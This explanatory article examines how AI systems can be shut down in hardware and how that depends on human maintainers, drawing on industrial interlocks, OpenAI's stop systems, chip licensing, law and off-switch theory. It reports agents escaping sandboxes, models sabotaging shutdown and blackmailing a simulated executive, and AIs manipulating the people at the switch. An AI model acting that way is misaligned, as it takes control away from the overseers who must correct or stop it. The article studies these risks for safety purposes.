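# Hardware shutdown of AI and its dependence on the people who maintain it

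## Interlocks, emergency stops and the people who maintain them

A hardware shutdown stops an AI system by acting on the chips, servers or power supply it runs on, whatever its software does. A program may fail to follow an instruction to stop, but it cannot run on a processor that has no power. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, concludes that instructions and training cannot secure a stop on their own, and that the controls must lie where the AI system cannot tamper with them. A switch with no data connection appears to meet that condition, but it still depends on people to test it, leave it connected, return it to service after use and decide when to throw it. Those people read messages, take advice and have targets to meet, so an AI system might be able to influence them to weaken the switch.

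Factories and chemical plants have depended for decades on the people who maintain interlocks and emergency stops, and most of the evidence about this dependence comes from there. To engineers, a safeguard is any guard, interlock, sensor or stop device that protects people from a machine or process. Its maintainers, broadly defined, are the people who test, repair, bypass, reset or operate it. The industrial evidence supports inferences about AI only to the extent that the mechanisms, and the jobs people do on them, are similar in both settings.

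### A robot behind a fence

An industrial robot arm often works inside a fence with a gate. The gate has an interlock, a device that lets a machine run only while a safety condition holds, in this case that the gate is closed, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a hazard. The European Union's Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Under the regulation, the arm must not start while the gate is open, and opening the gate must trigger a stop. If a person could reach the arm before it stopped moving, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed.

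An emergency stop, such as the red button on a machine's fence, is a stop that one human action sets off and that overrides all other functions. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these devices, the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting a machine means returning it to service after a trip or an emergency stop, and releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one. The standard also requires a design that lets people press the button without first weighing the consequences. This removes much of the judgement from the act, but somebody must still press the button. Perhaps for that reason, ISO allows the emergency stop only as a supplement to other safeguards, not as a replacement for them.

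How the arm comes to rest is a separate matter, and engineers recognise three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, so the machine stops without any control over its movement.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to rest, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency and restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode. In ABB's IRC5 robot controller, a category 1 stop means that the motors brake the arm for about a second before they lose power, as the manual explains under *Protective stop and emergency stop*. For that second the stop relies on drives and controls that still work. A category 0 stop asks nothing of them, but it is rougher, and rough stops have victims of their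 own. Perez gives the example of escalators, which slow gradually in routine halts because a sudden one can pitch riders forward.

### A furnace in a refinery

One unit of the Esso refinery in Rotterdam turns naphtha, a petroleum fraction, into a mixture of other hydrocarbons. Six gas-fired furnaces heat the tubes through which the product runs, according to Openbaar Ministerie's *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (2023), a statement of facts from the Dutch public prosecutors. The moving liquid carries the heat away, so if it stops while the burners stay alight, the tubes overheat and can burst. To prevent this, the furnaces have a trip, an automatic shutdown that occurs when a measured condition crosses a limit. When the flow drops too low, a valve cuts off the gas to the burners.

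A safety instrumented system carries out trips in a plant of this kind. It consists of separate sensors, logic and valves that bring an industrial process to a safe state. Lundteigen (2026) describes the sequence for a pressurised tank in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a university textbook chapter. A dedicated sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with a fixed limit set above the alarm level. If the pressure exceeds that limit, the controller switches a small electrically operated valve, which causes the main shutdown valve to close. Designers keep the safety system separate from the one that keeps the pressure steady in normal operation, so that a fault in the everyday controls does not also disable the protection.

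Sources use "interlock" and "trip" differently. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) calls the furnace's low-flow protection an interlock. In *Control systems*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says an interlock blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect, while a trip responds after the process has passed its limit. The usages are compatible if "interlock" names the device and "trip" the shutdown it triggers. HSE's distinction matters in practice because a blocking interlock releases itself when the condition clears, as when the gate closes, whereas a trip should not reset itself without good justification.

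A plant cannot always stop the way a robot does. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and Perez points out that cutting power or closing a valve without regard to that state can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore set the order of the shutdown steps in advance.

### What fail-safe design covers

Fail-safe equipment goes to its safe state when it loses power or signal. In some shutdown valves, air pressure holds the valve open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring closes the valve without anyone having to act. The drawback is lost production. Lundteigen notes that the same faults can occur when there is no emergency, so fail-safe devices tend to produce more false trips.

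The design also depends on someone having correctly identified the safe state, which is not always "off". A nuclear plant, for example, must keep its cooling water running. Perez describes the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train parked above the town was held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the hand brakes could not hold the train alone, and it rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

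Fail-safe design gives much less protection against a deliberate human act, because it responds to lost power and lost signals. When a person deliberately takes a trip out of service, power and signal may both be intact, and the process keeps running without the trip's protection.

### Four tasks that fall to people

The first of the four tasks is testing and repair. A shutdown valve may sit still for years, and if it has seized, normal operation won't reveal it. HSE says valves and other final elements are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in fifty years on average. If it is tested every year, the fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is useless roughly 1% of the time. Testing only every five years raises that to 5%. HSE's rule of thumb is to test at intervals of about a tenth of the expected time between failures,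 or between occasions when the plant needs the trip. Somebody has to keep to that interval for the life of the system, which Lundteigen puts at fifteen to thirty years, and repair any faults the tests find.

Testing a safeguard can require a bypass, which is a temporary suspension of the safeguard, with or without permission. In Lundteigen's example of a routine pressure sensor check, technicians isolate the sensor from the process and raise the pressure on it to the trip limit, and the control room confirms that the logic responds. Without a temporary block on the output, every such check would stop production. Schneider Electric, which sells safety systems, lists start-up, changes of process state, repair and the replacement of faulty instruments among the other reasons for a planned bypass. A furnace starting from cold may not yet have its normal flow, so without a bypass the low-flow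 trip would keep cutting off the gas. For robots, the European Union's regulation permits work with a guard open, provided that dangerous movements happen only under reduced risk and only while the operator keeps holding a control.

Professional bodies do not quite agree on when a safety trip may be bypassed. AIChE accepts that start-up may need a bypass and recommends a timer that ends it. IChemE, the British-based chemical engineers' institution, is stricter. It concluded from a fire at the Rotterdam refinery that nobody should remove a safety-critical trip except for maintenance or testing, however inconvenient the trip is. The fire gives some support to both positions. Some years earlier, the company had recognised the danger of leaving the low-flow trip in bypass and had programmed a timer to end any bypass after five minutes of low flow, but it had left the older manual switches in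 place beside the furnace. Operators thought five minutes too short and routinely used those switches without following the company's approval procedure. In August 2017 the flow stopped while the trip was in manual bypass and the burners were firing. A tube ruptured and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid burned. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of action for about a year. AIChE reports that the refinery's technical staff later studied the timer and found that five minutes had been enough.

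The operators' conduct is close to "defeating" a safeguard, which means making it ineffective without permission, so that the machine runs in a way its designer did not intend. The case is borderline because the company had fitted the switches itself and using them had become part of the operating procedure. Such ambiguity is common wherever some bypasses are legitimate, so a request for a bypass is not by itself a warning sign.

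Bypassing a trip for even a few days can greatly increase the share of demands it misses over a year, a demand being any occasion when the process needs the trip. If a trip normally fails on one demand in a thousand, bypassing it for 1% of the year, about three and a half days, with nothing in its place means it will miss roughly eleven in a thousand: ten because of the bypass and one because of the hardware. If an operator watches the gauge during those days, the total falls to about two in a thousand, on HSE's usual assumption that a person in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. This calculation is based on demands being spread evenly through the year, but they may well be more frequent during start-up. To limit the risk, plants control bypasses with permits, time limits and reviews.

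After a trip, someone has to reset the system. They should first find out why it tripped, and the rule that a restart needs a separate, deliberate action gives them time to do so. The mechanism itself cannot determine the cause. Fail-safe design makes false trips more likely, and a person who has seen many of them has some reason to expect that the latest one is false too. If they reset the system too early, the hazard returns immediately.

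The remaining step is deciding to stop. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, HSE would accept a human failure rate as low as one in a hundred, but no lower. Even the simplest decision can go wrong. Perez describes an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where in February 2026 a man fell and became trapped by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. The button was available both times, but two incidents cannot establish that the campaign caused the faster response.

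The decision to shut down is harder in a process plant, because stopping is expensive and the hazard may be only a reading on a screen. The worker who first sees the danger may also lack the authority to make it. United States federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and other workers generally have only a right to refuse dangerous work. After a refinery fire in 2012, California went further by allowing any refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one.

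### Three ways people come to weaken a safeguard

Maintainers may weaken a safeguard for their own reasons, as the Rotterdam operators did, or because someone else induces them to. That person may be a supervisor in a hurry or an outsider using social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or taking an action. An AI system may also induce them. In the most worrying case, a misaligned AI (one that pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend) manipulates maintainers, meaning it influences them through deception, pressure or bias instead of good reasons. Maintainers could also weaken a safeguard by following AI advice that was honest but wrong.

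The evidence on these three cases is very uneven. Accident investigations and workplace surveys provide direct evidence about people who act for their own reasons. Evidence on inducement by another person comes from investigations, records of real attacks, and experiments on how readily people comply with requests. There is far less evidence on AI systems, mainly experiments on persuasion by machines and tests of how AI models behave when they face shutdown. The industrial record can show how easily a trip is taken out of service once somebody wants it out, but it cannot settle whether an AI system would try to bring that about or whether maintainers would listen.

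Tests of AI models also provide little evidence about whether a model could influence a real maintainer. In some of the studies that Perez reviews, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism directly, without involving a human maintainer. In another, models blackmailed the executive responsible for decommissioning them, but the executive and the company were simulated. Perez adds that the dilemmas in such studies are stylised, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs in the real world.

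## How AI hardware can be shut down, and who would do it

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that experts doubt a kill switch would be enough to stop a large AI model, partly because the model may run in data centres around the world. The designers of these data centres try to avoid any single point of failure, and the company that built the model may not control all the data centres it runs in.

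AI agents complicate matters further. An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act on other systems, for example by sending messages or placing orders. The program and the model usually run on servers that belong to different firms, Perez points out, so stopping one leaves the other going. If the model stops answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the program's server goes down, the model still answers everyone else, and the program can start again on another machine. Perez lists six sites at which someone could halt an agent. They fall into five levels:

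| Level | What a stop does there | What it leaves untouched | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job (one training run, test or task) | Refuses the job any more output from the model | Other jobs, and instructions already issued | The developer's on-call staff, or a monitor they maintain |
| Server | Shuts down the machine that hosts the model or the agent's program | Copies on other servers | Administrators at the developer, its customer or a cloud company |
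| Network | Cuts the system off from tools, other machines or the internet | The computation itself | Network engineers, and whoever sets the agent's access to tools |
| Building power | Takes electricity away from the equipment | Copies in other buildings | Data-centre technicians or the electricity company |
| Chip (proposed) | Makes the processor refuse to work without permission | Chips that lack the mechanism | Whoever grants permission, and the technicians who service the chips |

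Shutting down an AI at any level does not recall messages already sent or reverse payments already made. The levels differ in how much they depend on software. Cutting the power is a true hardware off-switch, and a chip-level control might be one. Halting a job relies on one program to stop serving another, so it is not a hardware off-switch.

### Stopping a job at OpenAI

OpenAI's published halt procedures are software stops. The company tightened them after July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff paused all research runs of the most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the paused work job by job to decide what could safely resume. In industrial terms,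 this review was a reset. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work.

OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the company's rule, those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

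The rule puts the burden on whoever wants the job to continue. Staff who are used to false alarms are not allowed to assume that a new alarm is also false. But the rule still depends on people judging whether an alarm is genuine, and if they consult the same records as the investigators, part of their evidence comes from the model itself.

These arrangements failed on 20 September 2026. An agent in training found a gap in the network filtering around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan's account of the company's incident report, the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member responded within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute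 rule applied to this alert, the pause came about two hours late.

By November OpenAI had a central system for stopping its research jobs, called Control Room. It halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

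If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This design is fail-safe, but it isn't a hardware off-switch, because the power stays on, the processors can still run, and the stop works only while the software makes the check. Control Room covers only research work, since OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services.

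The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene. In September somebody knew of the alert within three minutes, so a faster stop command would have saved much time only if people were slow to carry out the decision rather than to make it.

In the longer term, OpenAI aims to take people out of the shutdown decision in the worst cases. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As a step in that direction, the company announced on 18 November that training work would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). People must still maintain the monitors, decide when a stopped job may resume, and test the automatic stop. The need for such testing became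 clear in September.

An automatic stop can respond only to what its monitor detects. Axios reports results that Anthropic, another AI developer, published from a test of its own monitor for sabotage by AI. In ten trials of each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only some of the time. Because Anthropic designed the attacks as a test, the results do not show what share of ordinary misbehaviour the monitor would miss. They do suggest that human responders will remain necessary for some time and will often have to act without an alarm.

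### Servers and networks

Administrators often shut down a server with a software command rather than by physically disconnecting it. A server may be a whole machine or, as Perez notes, one of several that share the same hardware. When an administrator shuts down a shared server, the processors keep running other users' work. A technician who disconnects a whole machine stops only that machine's processors. According to Axios, companies can turn off individual servers while a powerful system keeps running on the rest. Stopping every copy may therefore require administrators at several firms, and Perez found no legal instrument that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

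Like the fence around a robot, network controls keep a system away from things it could damage, but they do not stop its computation. OpenAI says it has designed the controls on its riskier research work so that one compromised component does not by itself open a route to the internet. The September agent still got out through a gap that the people responsible for the filtering had not closed. Blocking a single tool may not contain an agent either, because its program can retry, pick a substitute or find another route. Perez reports that during the Hugging Face breach, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify.

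Companies can also buy this kind of stop. MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. According to Axios, it blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Halting an entire account also interrupts a great deal of legitimate work.

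### Cutting the power

Cutting the electricity is the simplest way to physically stop AI hardware, but data-centre engineers work hard to prevent power loss. When the mains supply fails, batteries and generators take over, so the servers may keep running even if the electricity company disconnects the building. This is the opposite of fail-safe design, because engineers treat the loss of power as the fault to guard against. Cutting all power requires people who know the building and can isolate its backup supplies as well as the mains.

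Some equipment rooms have an emergency power-off button that cuts electricity to the whole room, mainly to protect staff and firefighters. People have set these buttons off by accident. Changes to electrical codes have made them optional in many data centres, so an owner worried about accidental shutdowns may be free to leave them out. Without a button, cutting the power can be slow. When fire broke out at the French company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site in March 2021, firefighters had difficulty getting the electricity cut.

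An attempt to stop an AI system would involve the same rooms, buttons and technicians, although none of these cases was such an attempt. The cases also show that owners can have ordinary commercial reasons to do without a physical cut-off. An AI system trying to get the cut-off removed could cite those same reasons.

Perez warns that even a power cut that works may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened. It also leaves the agent's earlier effects on other systems in place. A technician may therefore have good reason to hesitate before cutting the power, as a refinery operator may when stopping abruptly would release hazardous chemicals.

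### Chips that need permission to run

Several proposals would put the off-switch in the processor. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips. Perez describes the central idea as a security module that lets the chip work only while it holds a "periodically renewed license key". Perez also quotes a related option that James Petrie and Onni Aarne described in 2025, in which firmware, the low-level software built into a device, "would require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator" for the chip to keep working.

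Under a licensing scheme, an issuer grants a chip permission to run for a fixed period. The chip checks its licence as it operates and stops if the period ends without a renewal, so the issuer can shut it down by withholding the next licence. Unlike a machine with an emergency stop, which runs until somebody acts, a licensed chip also stops through neglect if no person or automatic service renews its licence.

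Stopping a chip by letting its licence expire takes time. If licences last 30 days and the issuer cannot cancel one early, a chip that the issuer decides on a random day to stop will run for another 15 days on average and 30 at worst. Daily licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but they would need thirty times as many renewals, and a fault that kept the issuer offline for more than a day would stop every chip that depended on it. An issuer worried about such outages would be tempted to grant longer licences, which would slow the shutdown further. Even daily licences could not match a 35-second software stop, so a licence looks better suited to denying computing power over days or weeks than to interrupting an agent in the middle of an attack.

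A licensing system would still depend on people. Somebody must decide who qualifies, approve renewals or maintain the service that approves them, and guard the means of issuing keys. Renewal would nearly always be the right decision, so the rare refusal would have to come from staff used to approving renewals, or from software that had nearly always approved them. Technicians would also have to replace faulty chips, and might need to run a chip whose licence check was broken. Industry calls this a bypass, and it would raise the same questions about who may authorise it and when it ends.

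The proposals also require a mechanism that is hard to evade and widely installed. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to circumvent them. Countries would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip carried the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne's firmware is software, so it would count as a hardware off-switch only if nothing running on the chip could alter it. Current export controls can't replace such a mechanism because they govern who may acquire a chip, not what it does afterwards.

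### What the law requires

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI. All seven have been enacted, but several are not yet in force. Only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use, for instance by letting a regulator suspend the service. No instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, where a hardware shutdown would act.

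The best-known provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, calls for a human overseer to be able to interrupt systems the Act classes as high-risk "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in the stop procedure, and the business using the system assigns the person who would use it. No public authority may use it. A separate article lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that power concerns the model's availability on the market.

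South Korean law comes closer to an emergency power. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads it across the central government without a dedicated body to use it. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

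The United States has no federal law of this kind, although its government has already caused a shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring them on 1 July. Officials gave the order but had no switch of their own, so the company's staff carried out the shutdown.

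The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill now before Congress, would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, suspend or end users' access to it, and shut it down. It would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime, and disobeying it could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

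Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a rival Senate bill from John Kennedy that would leave the companies in control of the switch.

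DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that under the Kill Switch Act, a company would disable or throttle its own technical processes, so the government would still rely on the company's cooperation. The bill does not call for a physical switch, and none of the capabilities it requires acts on servers, chips or power. Its closest provision is a list of graduated measures for the department to consider, including limiting the computing power a system receives. A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which an abrupt power cut could make harder.

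The bill would permit an order after certain incidents, including sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down. It does not specify who must commit the sabotage, so it could arguably cover sabotage by a person as well as by an AI system. But it excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

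The bill provides for an audit after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. It does not itself require the company to test its shutdown capability beforehand, though industrial safety engineers treat such testing as a continuous task. California has gone further, at least in its instructions to officials. In an executive order signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told them to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

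Even a tested switch is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers set out procedures in advance for how staff should escalate a problem, and rehearse them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one such threshold, within one company. Without an agreed threshold, the person on duty has to argue for a costly shutdown case by case, possibly against colleagues who want the work to continue.

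## Why an AI might try to influence the person at the switch

In 2002 Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, disputed the view that a powerful AI could be kept safely on sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. "Humans are not secure," he replied, arguing that an AI much more intelligent than a person could talk its keeper into releasing it. To make the point, he played the confined AI himself in two private online conversations of at least two hours each. A volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could let the AI out, and let it out both times.

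The exercise can show very little. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and nobody can examine how he got them because the players may reveal only the outcome. A human played the AI, so a gatekeeper who gave in did not release a real AI. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second session, the gatekeeper must keep talking, may not consult friends, and must accept whatever test results the AI's player reports. The rules also leave out people who have physical access to the system but no authority to release it, a position closer to that of many maintainers. In a 2012 paper on AI systems confined to answering questions, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also treated the human operators as a weak point that physical barriers do not remove.

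The exercise assumes that the AI would try to get out. Researchers later asked where that motive could come from in a machine with no survival instinct.

### When a machine gains from having an off-switch

A machine that pursues a goal usually can't reach it after a shutdown, so it has an incentive to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Russell and three colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have the opposite incentive. They describe a machine that is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or presses the off-switch. The machine aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know for certain what that is.

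Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. That is 4 more than acting at once, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone.

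Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 that comes to 2, the same as acting at once, and with a less reliable human the machine does better by ignoring the switch. The break-even point is the same as the machine's own chance of being wrong, so it falls as the machine becomes more confident:

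| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

HSE's lowest acceptable figure for human failure in a process plant was one in a hundred. Error rates from plants may not carry over to judgements about AI, but if they did, a machine that was 99% sure it was right would gain nothing by deferring to even the best-prepared operator. Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

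The human's choice must also be informative. If the switch goes off at random, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. A machine of this kind would gain little from misleading its operator, because a misled operator's veto is less informative.

The result depends on the machine having the right goal and the right uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in specifying what the machine should value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the machine and the human each information that the other lacks. Even when they share the same goal and the human is fully rational, the machine may avoid shutdown, and some obvious remedies make the problem worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms under several models of human error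 that a machine without uncertainty will disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found, however, that a machine with too little confidence in its own estimates is ineffective, so a company that wants a more useful product has a reason to make it more confident. They also assumed that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

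### When a machine gains from staying on

Suppose a machine is certain of its goal and expects a gain of V from running. If people shut it down with probability q, and a shutdown is worth nothing to it, its expected gain is (1 − q)V. With V = 10 and q = 0.4, that is 6. Lowering q to 0.3 raises the expected gain to 7, so the machine benefits overall if lowering q uses up less than 1 unit of value.

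The formula gives the same result however q is lowered. For a hardware shutdown, q is the chance that somebody decides to stop the machine multiplied by the chance that the mechanism then works. Persuading the decision-maker to hold off lowers the first probability, while a missed test or a bypass left in place after it is no longer needed lowers the second. So in theory, the incentive to influence people extends to everyone who maintains the switch. But it applies only to a machine that can take the switch into account and affect it. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, almost certainly can't take into account that people can turn it off, and it has no means of preventing them.

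Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the behaviour they wanted instead. An AI is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. At a minimum it must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers;
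- preserve their ability to shut it down, including in any new systems it builds.

The arithmetic above is the reason for the ban on manipulation. For almost any goal, a machine that expects its programmers to interfere can do better by changing their minds, and a rule that protected only the physical button would leave it free to use this easier method. The third requirement would make the AI help maintain its own off-switch.

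Soares and colleagues thought that penalising deception would be inadequate, because the machine would still have a reason to influence its programmers' beliefs and would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover. They wanted a design that never gave the machine that reason.

Another option is to reward the machine for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 10 from running. If the reward for shutdown is 3, it will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button. If the reward for shutdown is 15, it has an incentive to get the button pressed, and if it can't press the button itself, it may do deliberate harm so that somebody else will. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. They add that a machine can make shutdown less likely without manipulating anyone. For example, it might take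 extra care to keep its new components under human control, and its programmers might rightly trust it more for that.

### Making the machine indifferent

Both incentives disappear if the reward for shutting down equals what the machine would have gained by running. Armstrong devised a method, called utility indifference, that keeps the two equal as circumstances change. If somebody presses the button, the machine receives the ordinary reward for shutting down plus a correction equal to the value it expected had nobody pressed the button minus the value it expected from shutting down. In the earlier example, it now expects (1 − q)V + qV = V, which does not depend on q, so the machine gains nothing by changing q.

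One fault Soares and colleagues found in the version they analysed is that the machine will make no effort to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. When it writes software to control heavy machinery, it will not make that software obey the shutdown button if doing so takes even slightly more effort. By the same reasoning, it would not go to any trouble to report a broken switch.

The other fault is that the machine plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the machine if it comes up heads and nothing if it comes up tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the machine can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, and because the machine values a shutdown at what it expects when the button is unpressed, it rates this plan at 10. The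 arm is harmless, but the same logic can extend to people. If the programmers tend to shut the machine down whenever things go especially well by its own measure, it has an incentive to change that tendency. A method meant to remove the motive for manipulation can therefore bring it back. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this fault, but regarded the first as harder to repair.

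### What Thornley's theorems add

Soares and colleagues studied machines that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about a wider class of machines, using weaker assumptions about how consistent a machine's choices are. When he writes that a machine "wants" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

According to the first theorem, a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will make a press less likely if it can do so without giving up anything it values. If it prefers the button pressed, it will try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the machine thinks at least one step ahead and does not mind tampering in itself.

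The second concerns how often a machine will have such a preference. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the machine always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, and can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer one run to the other, and so will have a preference about whether somebody presses the button.

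The third theorem concerns patience. A useful machine should prefer finding 101 facts in the next period to finding 50 in this one. Thornley shows that such a machine would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Patience is part of what makes a machine useful, but the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent shutdown.

Developers could train the machine to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because "tampering" covers many kinds of behaviour, including misleading arguments. The machine might learn to avoid only the kinds its trainers tested. Its aversion might also be strong enough in training but too weak when it had more to gain from tampering.

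Thornley would drop the assumption that a machine can rank every pair of outcomes, so that it has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also relies on gaps in the machine's preferences. It requires that the machine never cause its own shutdown when people want it to keep running, and that its preferences about its task be independent of its preferences about the switch.

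Experiments with this approach are at an early stage. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that such an agent will pick the short run about half the time even when the long one offers far more coins, a loss he calls a "safety tax". How much of this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown without this training.

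### Objections to the theory

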